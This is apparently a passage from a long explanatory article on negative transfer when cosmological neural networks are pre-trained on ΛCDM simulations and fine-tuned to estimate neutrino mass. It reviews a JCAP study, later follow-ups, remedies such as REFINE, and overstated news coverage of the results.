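| Share of 0.10 eV universes detected | 98% | 16% |

Network A has four times the squared error but misses far fewer signals. Its offset is the same for every universe, so using massless simulations to set the threshold cancels it out. The study's squared errors don't distinguish an offset that the analyst could correct from scatter that hides a signal.

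### What the errors mean in electronvolts

To convert a mean squared error on the study's scale from 0 to 1 into electronvolts, take the square root and multiply by the range of simulated masses, 0.99 eV. An error of 0.01 looks small, but it corresponds to

√0.01 × 0.99 eV ≈ 0.1 eV

This is more than 0.059 eV, the smallest total mass that laboratory experiments allow. The study's networks did worse than this example. Their lowest error with the marked power spectrum was about 0.17 eV, or a mean squared error of about 0.03. Detecting a mass of 0.059 eV at 3σ would require an error of about 0.02 eV, or a mean squared error of 0.0004, roughly 70 times lower.

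These networks would therefore probably miss a realistic neutrino mass with or without pre-training. The next table gives a rough idea of the missed detections at a 5% false-alarm rate, assuming that the networks' estimates scatter by the same amount at every mass. The first scatter value is the networks' lowest error, and the second is invented to represent a somewhat worse network.

| True neutrino mass | Missed with a scatter of 0.17 eV | Missed with a scatter of 0.20 eV |
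|---|---|---|
| 0.06 eV | 90% | 91% |
| 0.1 eV | 85% | 87% |
| 0.2 eV | 68% | 74% |
| 0.4 eV | 24% | 36% |

The extra scatter makes a clear difference at 0.4 eV, a mass that current data exclude, but almost none at 0.06 eV. Pre-training might, however, determine whether a more precise method detects a realistic mass.

A positive estimate would also not show that a network had detected neutrino mass. Suppose the best fit to data from a massless universe is exactly zero, with an uncertainty of 0.17 eV. The network has trained only on masses between 0.01 and 1.0 eV, so the answer that minimises its squared error is the average of the values in that range, weighted by how well they fit the data. That average is about 0.14 eV. For a true mass of 0.06 eV, the same calculation gives about 0.17 eV. Without massless universes for comparison, an analyst could mistake either number for evidence of massive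 neutrinos.

### What a direct test would need

A direct test would use groups of simulated universes with fixed neutrino masses, including zero. Quijote already has 500 runs each at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 eV, and 500 massless runs whose initial particle positions were set by the same method. The team would fine-tune one group of networks and train another from scratch, using the same 50 neutrino simulations for both. For each network, they would set a threshold that the estimates for 5% of the massless universes (25 of 500) exceed. They would count a missed detection when the estimate for a universe with massive neutrinos fell below that threshold. Repeating the comparison with other selections of 50 simulations would show whether any difference came from pre-training or from the choice of examples.

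Five hundred massless runs are enough to measure a 5% false-alarm rate, but a 3σ threshold would allow only about one false alarm in 740 universes. Measuring that rate reliably would take many thousands of runs, or an assumption about how the estimates are distributed.

The test should also vary σ8, since confusion with σ8 is the suspected cause of the problem. Quijote's fixed-mass runs all have a σ8 of 0.834, so a threshold that works on them might produce many false alarms in universes with massless neutrinos and a different σ8. The ΛCDM test set has about 4,900 massless-neutrino universes with varied σ8, but those simulations used a different method to place particles, and a network might respond to that difference as well as to the neutrinos.

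Full posteriors would make the test more informative. Krishnaraj and colleagues suggest trying normalizing flows, a kind of network that can output a posterior, and expect broadly similar results. The team could then check whether the networks' 68% ranges contain the true mass in about 68% of universes. If pre-training only widened the ranges, researchers would miss more signals but would know their measurement was imprecise. Narrow ranges around the wrong mass would be worse, because they could lead researchers to rule out the correct mass.

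Testing whether a network can detect unfamiliar physics would require leaving an entire kind of new physics out of training. For example, the team could fine-tune a network on massive neutrinos, then test it on simulated universes with f(R) gravity or unusual ripples in the early universe. The network would also need a way to flag data that fit none of its answers.

### Studies that did test detection

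Other cosmologists have directly tested whether networks can detect new physics. In *Seeking New Physics in Cosmology with Bayesian Neural Networks*, Mancarella, Kennedy and colleagues (2020) trained networks to label power spectra instead of estimating their parameters. One network classified spectra as ΛCDM or not. Another sorted them into ΛCDM, f(R) gravity, evolving dark energy, a theory in which gravity leaks into an extra dimension, and a "random" class. The team created the random class by distorting power spectra with randomly generated features, as a stand-in for theories that nobody has proposed.

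In a Bayesian neural network, each weight is a probability distribution instead of a single number. Mancarella and colleagues passed each test spectrum through the network 500 times, drawing new weights each time, and used the variation in its answers to estimate how reliable each label was. They also set the criteria for a detection in advance; a 2σ detection, for instance, required a ΛCDM probability of at most about 4.6%.

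The five-class network labelled 94.9% of the test spectra correctly, and the two-class network 95.8%. Mancarella and colleagues then looked for the weakest new physics that the five-class network could separate from ΛCDM with at least 95% probability. For f(R) gravity, this was an f_R0 of about 10⁻⁷ in magnitude, 3,000 times smaller than the largest value in the transfer study. They had several advantages over the transfer study, including spectra from four dates in cosmic history and much smaller length scales. They also left out neutrino mass, which can imitate or hide the effects of modified gravity.

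Mancarella and colleagues also tested a kind of departure from ΛCDM that was absent from training. They changed the growth index, which describes how quickly matter clumps and is about 0.55 in general relativity. The network could identify a spectrum as non-ΛCDM when the index was below about 0.52 or above about 0.59.

In *Classifying Modified Gravity and Dark Energy Theories with Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024), Thummel, Bose and colleagues added massive neutrinos and baryonic feedback, the process by which exploding stars and black holes push gas around. They trained a network on 20,000 spectra per class, and it labelled 95.1% of the test spectra correctly. It mislabelled about 5% of universes with evolving dark energy as ΛCDM, which is the kind of missed-signal rate that the transfer study lacks.

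Thummel and colleagues then trained a network without neutrino mass or baryonic feedback and tested it on spectra that had both. Its accuracy fell to 50%, and for most classes it labelled the majority of spectra "random". They take this as evidence that the random class can flag physics missing from the other classes. That evidence is weaker than it seems, because they made the random training examples from spectra that already included both effects, so the network could simply have learned to associate those effects with the random label.

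Another of their experiments shows that unfamiliar physics can cause a false alarm instead of a missed signal. They trained two networks to distinguish ΛCDM from f(R) gravity, but included massive neutrinos in the ΛCDM examples for only one of them. When they tested both on ΛCDM universes with massive neutrinos, the network trained without them often misclassified those universes as f(R) gravity. The other rarely did, and the two networks' accuracies differed by about 14 percentage points. The type of mistake depends partly on which outputs a network can give. A network that can only adjust the ΛCDM parameters may fit the neutrino signal by changing σ8, while one with f(R) gravity as a possible output may indicate new physics of the wrong kind.

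Neither study compared pre-trained networks with networks trained from scratch, so neither can show whether pre-training leads to more missed signals. But they do show that researchers can measure false alarms and missed signals with networks no more complicated than those in the transfer study. The five-class networks had only 6,605 trainable parameters.

Researchers can also check for unfamiliar physics without training a network to label it. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a practical guide, recommends training a model on simulations to calculate how probable a set of data is. If the real data are far less probable than any training example, the simulations are probably missing something. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Cosmology with Scale-Dependent Normalizing Flows* (2025) tested a related method on small simulated universes containing gas and galaxies. The method used simulations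 from one program, Astrid, as its baseline and identified those from two others, IllustrisTNG and SIMBA, as unfamiliar. The differences were easier to detect when the maps included smaller scales.

These checks can't resolve a perfect degeneracy. As *Mitigating Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference for Galaxy Clustering* (2025) explains, a single observation can confidently reveal a mismatch only if the simulator would almost never produce that observation. If a ΛCDM universe with a different σ8 would have the same power spectrum as a universe with massive neutrinos, no method could tell them apart from that spectrum alone. The marked power spectrum separates the effects of σ8 and neutrino mass much better, so a check trained on marked spectra from ΛCDM might flag heavy neutrinos even when a pre-trained network underestimates their mass. The ΛCDM simulations needed to test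 this already exist.

### What the authors said and what the news reports claimed

Bayer told Gizmodo that the network struggled when new physics "overlaps with directions it has already learned", and that researchers need to know when earlier training helps and "when it might mislead". These comments stay close to the study's results. The Gizmodo article goes further and says that the AI missed potential clues to physics beyond the standard model, but the study did not count missed clues.

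The paper's wording may have encouraged this reading. In their conclusion, Krishnaraj and colleagues warn that pre-training may "hinder the discovery of new physics if not carefully safeguarded". Their experiment measured how accurate the estimates were, not how likely a discovery was, though the concern is a reasonable one for future work.

The networks in the study had trained on the new physics, and the extra error in neutrino mass faded as they received more examples. The study found no evidence for a much stronger claim by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA in *Штучний інтелект прискорює пошук нових законів Всесвіту* (2026), that neural networks become so dependent on earlier knowledge that they literally lose the ability to notice new laws of physics.

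Some of the headlines SISSA Medialab lists say AI "must" unlearn old physics to make discoveries, while others say it "may need to". The second wording is closer to the paper, which uses the word "unlearn" for the neutrino case. But a network trained from scratch has nothing to unlearn, so unlearning can't be a general requirement for AI to find new physics.

Tech Times reports that a pre-trained network with a few hundred extended-model simulations matched one trained from scratch on "several thousand". No network in the study trained on that many, since the largest extended set had 2,048 simulations in total. The article also says that the networks "misclassify" neutrino mass, but they estimated numbers and did not sort universes into classes. The article's claim that the same failure applies to any science using this approach is a prediction, since the study found the problem in its preferred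 design in only one case.

The study did not test evolving dark energy, because w stayed constant over time in every simulated universe. Coverage can give the impression that it did. Gizmodo mentions evolving dark energy among the extensions that take a lot of computing power to simulate, and InternetUA names dark energy among the open questions that motivate such work, but neither says outright that the networks learned to measure evolving dark energy.

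Bayer told Gizmodo that the team's next experiments would include uncertainties in how galaxies form, gaps in a survey's sky coverage, and noise. These would make the simulations more like real observations. To find out whether pre-training causes missed discoveries, the team would also have to set a detection threshold and count the signals that fall below it.

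## Whether later studies found the same failure, and what reduces it

In 2026, Yamamoto and Bayer published the closest follow-up so far to the JCAP paper, which Bayer co-wrote. They also pre-trained networks on simple simulations and fine-tuned them on more complicated ones. The added physics could again be mistaken for a change in σ8, but pre-training did no visible harm. Two other teams compared pre-trained networks with networks trained from scratch on cosmological data and found at most a faint trace of negative transfer. But none of the three studies fine-tuned a network to estimate a new physical effect alongside parameters it had already learned, which is where the original failure appeared.

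### A follow-up with gas physics

The simplest simulations include only gravity. Hydrodynamical simulations also follow gas and include baryonic feedback, which pushes some of the gas out of dense regions. This lowers small-scale power, as a smaller σ8 would. A network trained on gravity-only simulations should therefore learn a rule for σ8 that fails once feedback is added, much as the ΛCDM rule fails once neutrinos have mass.

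Yamamoto and Bayer pre-trained on universes made with FastPM, a program that saves time by calculating gravity on a mesh in a small number of steps. They ran 10,000 universes with 20 steps each and another 10,000 more accurate ones with 200 steps each. They then fine-tuned on 10 to 700 simulations from CAMELS, a public collection made for machine learning. Ωm and σ8 vary from one universe to the next in all of these sets, while the other ΛCDM parameters are fixed. The CAMELS runs with gas also vary four settings that control the strength of feedback.

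A 20-step FastPM run takes about one CPU-hour, and a 200-step run takes about 9.5. The table shows the savings from 2,000 of the 20-step runs, which together take less computing than one CAMELS simulation with gas.

| Power spectrum | CPU-hours per CAMELS run | Reduction in CAMELS runs needed | Reduction in total computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matter in gravity-only runs | 250 | about 90% | 8.8 times |
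| Dark matter in runs with gas | 3,000 | 85% | 6.8 times |
| All matter in runs with gas | 3,000 | about 80% | 4.7 times |

The saving shrinks down the table, as FastPM leaves out more of the relevant physics. The last column counts the pre-training simulations, which the tenfold saving in the JCAP study does not. For the gravity-only case, one set of these simulations took more computing than it saved. Its 10,000 runs with 200 steps took about 95,000 CPU-hours, while training from scratch needed only about 70,000 to reach the same accuracy. The same set did save computing for the runs with gas. It also produced the most accurate networks, better than any trained from scratch, regardless of the number of CAMELS runs.

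Like the JCAP study's count, these figures leave out validation runs. Every network used 100 of them, and including them would reduce the gravity-only saving in CAMELS runs from tenfold to about threefold.

The networks output full posteriors, so Yamamoto and Bayer could also check their calibration (whether the stated uncertainties were right). With 10 or 25 CAMELS runs, the networks were somewhat overconfident, though the pre-trained ones were generally less so. With 50 or more, networks with and without pre-training were well calibrated.

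### Why pre-training did no visible harm

Yamamoto and Bayer write that the degeneracy between feedback and σ8 might have caused negative transfer, but that they did not see any. One possible reason is that they used only the ordinary power spectrum, with which the JCAP study also found no negative transfer. Another is that their networks didn't have to estimate the strength of feedback. In the JCAP study, the network had to learn during fine-tuning to estimate a new parameter from small-scale signals. Yamamoto and Bayer's networks only had to learn to rely less on those signals, and they could correct the average effect of feedback by shifting every estimate of σ8 upward, which takes few examples to learn.

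A network that outputs a posterior can also widen its range for σ8 when any confusion remains, which the JCAP networks could not do. But this is probably not the main reason, at least if Krishnaraj and colleagues were right to expect similar results from networks that output posteriors.

Yamamoto and Bayer's scoring could have hidden some harm, because they don't report results for Ωm and σ8 separately. Their score is the average negative logarithm of the probability density that a network assigns to the true values of both parameters together, so lower is better. In the JCAP study, the total error fell slightly while estimates of σ8 got worse, and the same could happen here if estimates of Ωm improved enough.

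The scores also show that these power spectra contain little information about the two parameters. With both parameters rescaled to run from −1 to 1, a network that ignored the data and spread its probability evenly would score ln 4, or about 1.39. The savings in the table are for reaching a score of 1, at which a network assigns the true values only about 1.5 times as much probability density as the even spread does. The best networks scored about 0.5, or 2.4 times as much density. One reason is that each cube is only 25 megaparsecs divided by h on a side, with 1/64,000 the volume of a Quijote cube, so chance has a large effect. If no network can separate feedback from σ8 in such data, pre-training can't make the separation much worse.

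The team could run a stricter test without new simulations, because the feedback settings of every CAMELS run are known. It could add these settings as four more outputs, leave them unused in pre-training as the JCAP study did with its dummy nodes, and report the error in each parameter.

### Weak lensing with 60 simulations

*Field-level weak lensing cosmology with 60 simulations using multifidelity simulation-based inference* (Saoulis, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is the most realistic of the later studies. Weak lensing is the slight distortion of distant galaxies' images by the matter in front of them. The team made mock versions of a real lensing survey, the Kilo-Degree Survey, that included its gaps in sky coverage, noise in the galaxies' shapes and errors in their distances.

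The team pre-trained on about 100,000 mock surveys whose matter maps came from a fast statistical method, then fine-tuned on surveys made from full gravity simulations. Both stages had the same nine parameters: seven cosmological ones, including neutrino mass and w, and two for intrinsic alignment, the tendency of neighbouring galaxies to point in related directions even without lensing. Fine-tuning on 60 simulations was enough to give accurate posteriors, which were tighter than those from networks trained from scratch on five to ten times as many. The team placed the survey area in 20 positions within each simulation and varied the noise four times, so each simulation gave 80 training examples, compared with one per neutrino universe in the JCAP study.

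Single networks fine-tuned on fewer than about 100 simulations were overconfident. The simpler pre-training data had allowed slightly more precise measurements, and Saoulis and colleagues suggest that the networks inherited this precision and had to "unlearn" it. Averaging the posteriors of nine fine-tuned networks reduced the problem enough that 60 simulations sufficed. All nine started from the same pre-trained weights but used different splits of the simulations into training and validation sets. Averaging would be easy to try on the neutrino networks, but it can't remove an error they all share.

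Saoulis and colleagues checked each parameter for negative transfer. For each one, the table shows the width of the range of possible values before using the data, divided by the width afterward. A value of 1 means the network learned nothing about that parameter. All the networks in the table trained on the full set of 530 simulations.

| Parameter | Trained from scratch | Pre-trained |
|---|---|---|
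| σ8 | 5.41 | 5.67 |
| Ωm | 2.68 | 2.92 |
| w | 1.05 | 1.25 |
| Neutrino mass | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| β_IA (how alignment depends on the mass of the surrounding clump) | 1.11 | 1.06 |

Pre-training improved the first three. The improvement in w is striking because a network trained from scratch could barely measure it, even with every simulation available. Pre-training made the result for β_IA slightly worse, by more than the quoted uncertainty of 0.01 on each value, and Saoulis and colleagues say this may be negative transfer. They speculate that the fast recipe doesn't produce realistic clumps of matter, so pre-training may have taught the network to ignore a signal that depends on them. If so, the cause differs from the one proposed for neutrino mass, where the network had learned to use the signal for something else.

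This study can't show whether the neutrino failure would recur in lensing data, because none of its networks measured neutrino mass. The full comparison also used 530 simulations, while the JCAP failure was worst with about 50. For smaller training sets, the team plotted separate results only for σ8, Ωm and w, and pre-training helped with σ8 and Ωm at every size.

A result from Saoulis and colleagues supports the JCAP team's explanation for why frozen networks did badly. When they froze the part of their network that compresses the data, it did worse than fine-tuning the whole network with few simulations, but nearly caught up with 530. The JCAP study's frozen design instead fell behind as simulations were added, which makes sense if its features had lost information about neutrino mass. In the lensing study by Saoulis and colleagues, pre-training had already covered all nine parameters,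 so the frozen part kept most of the information needed for the second stage.

### A network trained on particle collisions

In *OmniCosmos*, Mikuni, Elsharkawy and Nachman started with a network trained outside cosmology, on a billion jets, the sprays of particles that fly out of high-energy collisions. They then fine-tuned it to estimate Ωm and σ8 from the positions of up to 5,000 massive clumps of matter in a simulated universe.

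They report results for the two parameters separately, using R², the share of the variation in the true values that the estimates account for. With 600 training universes from the CAMELS-SAM collection, pre-training raised R² from 0.83 to 0.88 for Ωm and from 0.89 to 0.91 for σ8. With nearly 20,000 Quijote universes, it raised R² by only 0.011 and 0.003, respectively. Pre-training did not lower R² for either parameter at any training-set size they tried on CAMELS-SAM.

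This does test for negative transfer, but the test is easy to pass. Jets have no σ8, so the network had never learned a rule for σ8 that could turn out to be wrong. The universes also followed ΛCDM, so there was no added physics that the network could confuse with σ8.

Mikuni and colleagues deliberately produced negative transfer by pre-training a network on 10 million artificial sets of random points. With the 600 CAMELS-SAM universes, it reached only 0.58 for Ωm and 0.61 for σ8, far below a network trained from scratch. With 100 Quijote universes, it predicted roughly the average σ8 every time. They conclude that this pre-training was worse than starting from random weights. The comparison is not quite fair, because they froze most of the pre-trained network during fine-tuning, while all the weights could change in the network trained from scratch. Testing a network with random weights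 frozen in the same way would show how much of the damage came from the artificial data rather than the freezing.

### Theory for very small training sets

The harm in the JCAP study was greatest with the fewest neutrino simulations. Theoretical work from 2026 on linear regression suggests one possible reason. In linear regression, the estimate is a weighted sum of the inputs, and training sets the weights.

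*Why Transfer Learning Fails Under Target Non-Identifiability* (Kobayashi, 2026) studied cases where the new data can't determine every coefficient. Suppose the rule has the form y = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂, but x₁ and x₂ are equal in every training example. The examples then determine only the sum a₁ + a₂. If the sum is 2, training from scratch will typically settle on the smallest coefficients that fit, 1 and 1. A network that starts from pre-trained values of 3 and −1 already fits every example, so training doesn't change them.

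The two rules give different results when the inputs are not equal. For x₁ = 1.1 and x₂ = 0.9, the first gives 2.0 and the second gives 2.4. If the coefficients 3 and −1 are also correct for the new task, the model has learned something from pre-training that it could not have learned from the new data. If 1 and 1 are correct, pre-training has caused an error that could not be detected from the training data.

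Kobayashi worked out when the harm outweighs the benefit for a method that splits each coefficient into a part shared by both tasks and a part specific to one. The exact condition depends on the true coefficients, which nobody knows in practice, so Kobayashi derived a substitute that researchers can check from their data if they assume a limit on how much the coefficients differ between tasks. Kobayashi ran tests only on synthetic data.

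Reducing the influence of a bad pre-trained model doesn't necessarily help. *Transfer Learning of Linear Regression with Multiple Pretrained Models* (2026) considers a method that gives poor pre-trained models a weight close to zero. If the coefficients outnumber the examples by more than two, this method can still do worse than ignoring those models. When the data don't determine a coefficient, even a tiny weight on its pre-trained value is enough to determine the estimate.

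A linear rule for estimating neutrino mass from the marked power spectrum would have 79 coefficients, one for each input. Fifty simulations are too few to determine them all, and 1,400 are more than enough. By this measure, the risky range ends at about 77 simulations, which roughly fits the pattern in the JCAP study. But the match may be a coincidence, because the real networks are not linear, and weight decay and dropout also affect what they learn from few examples.

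### Mixing simulations of different accuracy

Krishnaraj and colleagues mention one remedy from other work, training on simulations of several levels of accuracy. They cite *Simulation-Efficient Cosmological Inference with Multi-Fidelity SBI* (Thiele, Bayer and Takeishi, 2025), which tried two ways of doing this on cosmological simulations. Feature matching trains a network to form nearly the same internal representation of a rough simulation and an accurate one of the same universe, so that what it learns from the many rough simulations carries over to the accurate ones. Knowledge distillation trains one network to reproduce another's outputs. The benefit was largest for small simulation budgets and difficult problems.

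Thiele and colleagues changed the accuracy of the simulations, not the physics, so their results don't show that either technique prevents negative transfer. Including massive neutrinos in the rough simulations might prevent it. The network would then train on neutrino mass and σ8 together from the start, and would never learn that a shortage of small-scale power must mean a low σ8. This approach would be less general, since each new kind of physics would need its own set of rough simulations. At one CPU-hour per simulation, as in Yamamoto and Bayer's small cubes, it could still be worthwhile.

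### Adding a second network beside the first

Xu, Nakada and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Feature Integration is Sufficient to Prevent Negative Transfer*, propose a more general remedy, called REFINE, and prove a guarantee for it. They freeze the pre-trained network and train a second network next to it, using only data from the new task. The final estimate combines the two:

g(x) = v · f(x) + u × r(x)

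Here x is the input, f(x) is the list of features from the frozen network, and r(x) is the output of the new network. Training adjusts v, u and the new network. If the old features are useful, the new network only has to learn a small correction. If they are useless or misleading, v can shrink towards zero and the new network can learn the task by itself.

For neutrinos, f could be the ten features from the JCAP study's frozen ΛCDM network, and r could take all 79 values of the marked power spectrum as input. The second stage could then recover information that the ten features had lost.

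The guarantee concerns how fast the error shrinks as examples are added. Xu and colleagues prove that, apart from logarithmic factors and a small term for fitting v, the average squared error above the unavoidable noise falls at least as fast as

n^(−2β / (2β + d))

where n is the number of examples, d the number of inputs, and β measures how smooth the true relationship is. This is the best rate that training from scratch can guarantee. But it doesn't mean much for 50 universes. With 79 inputs and β = 2.5, the exponent is about −0.06, so halving the error would take more than 100,000 times as many examples. Real networks learn from power spectra much faster than that, because the 79 values vary together in only a few ways. The theorem doesn't use this fact, and it allows REFINE to do worse than training from scratch by a constant factor.

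The experiments are therefore more informative. The table shows the percentage of test examples classified correctly in four of the seven main comparisons Xu and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference.

| Pre-training data and new task | From scratch | Frozen features, new output layer | REFINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photos in 100 categories, then photos in 10 others | 56.6 | 38.9 | 54.4 |
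| Photos in 10 categories, then a different photo collection | 48.7 | 50.3 | 53.4 |
| One set of handwritten digits, then another | 62.1 | 67.0 | 70.1 |
| Book reviews, then reviews of kitchen products | 71.7 | 66.7 | 72.7 |

REFINE beat training from scratch in six of the seven cases. In the exception (first row), frozen features alone did nearly 18 percentage points worse than training from scratch, while REFINE did two points worse. So in practice REFINE greatly reduced negative transfer but did not always eliminate it.

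Xu and colleagues also tested a case that somewhat resembles new physics. They took a model pre-trained on gene activity in separated cells and used the second network to add each cell's position in the tissue, which the original model had never seen. They did not test REFINE on cosmological data, but trying it on the neutrino simulations would need no new runs, and there is some reason for modest optimism. The new network would still have to learn about neutrino mass from the same 50 universes, so it would probably do no better on Mν than training from scratch. That would be enough if the old features still helped with the other parameters.

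### From a small network to foundation models

Krishnaraj and colleagues write that their results illustrate "both the promise and the pitfalls of foundation models for physics" and that the work could inform searches for physics beyond the Standard Model of particle physics. Yamamoto and Bayer also see their savings as a reason to build foundation models from simulations.

In *Foundation Models for Astrophysics*, Zhao and Ting (2026) ask for a large network, broad pre-training data, and evidence that what a foundation model learned still helps when the task, instrument or population changes, with few or no new labelled examples. They find that many astronomical models copy the design of foundation models, but that clear demonstrations of this kind of transfer are rare.

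By that definition, the JCAP networks are not foundation models. They were small, and their pre-training data covered a single theory and contained only one kind of summary. Their size matters less than the narrow data. Zhao and Ting themselves cite a plain fully connected network that transferred well between stellar spectra of different resolution.

The experiment follows the kind of test they ask for. It changes the physics between the two stages, limits the number of new examples, and compares the result with training from scratch. By their standard, the outcome was mixed. What the networks had learned about ΛCDM parameters carried over to universes with neutrinos, but it didn't help them measure neutrino mass, and with the marked power spectrum it hindered that measurement.

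Much larger models could fail in the same way, depending mostly on what they train on. A model of any size trained only on ΛCDM could learn the same misleading link between small-scale power and σ8. Zhao and Ting similarly warn that if researchers build physics into a network's design too rigidly, it "can suppress the very effect one hoped to find". Developers often freeze a foundation model and train only a small addition for each task, but freezing was the worst option in the JCAP study.

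The JCAP result may not apply to a model trained on many kinds of physics. If the training data included universes with and without massive neutrinos, training would have favored telling the two effects apart. Zhao and Ting call models trained on the solutions of many different physical equations at once the closest the field has come to transferable physics, though only for clean data and known equations. The JCAP study is best read as a warning about narrow pre-training, and it gives little basis for predicting how a broad model would handle an effect absent from its training data.

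Pre-training of any kind also has limited benefits. Zhao and Ting report that where labelled examples are plentiful, pre-trained models in astronomy often fail to beat networks trained directly on the task. The cosmological studies mostly agree. The gains in *OmniCosmos* nearly vanished with thousands of universes, and the JCAP networks' gains faded with larger training sets. An exception is Yamamoto and Bayer's most accurate pre-training set, whose advantage lasted up to the 700 runs they had.

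### The next tests

The JCAP team wants to add galaxy formation, noise and masks (gaps in a survey's sky coverage) to its tests and find out which questions in cosmology benefit most from transfer learning, according to Gizmodo.

Other studies have already made some of these additions. Saoulis and colleagues included masks and noise in their mock surveys, and pre-training still helped. Yamamoto and Bayer used simulations with gas, which covered part of the uncertainty about galaxies. In both studies, every parameter was either present in both training stages or one the network never had to estimate. Saoulis and colleagues list adding new parameters after pre-training as a problem for future work, and mention that others have tried dummy outputs.

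More realistic data could make negative transfer disappear only because noise and masks hide too much of the neutrino signal for any network to measure. The results would then look like those of the lensing networks, which learned nothing about neutrino mass with or without pre-training. To avoid mistaking this for a success, the team would need to first confirm that a network trained from scratch can measure the new parameter, and report each parameter separately. As surveys improve and noise falls, however, Saoulis and colleagues expect that differences between the two sets of simulations will show up more clearly, and that pre-training may then help less.
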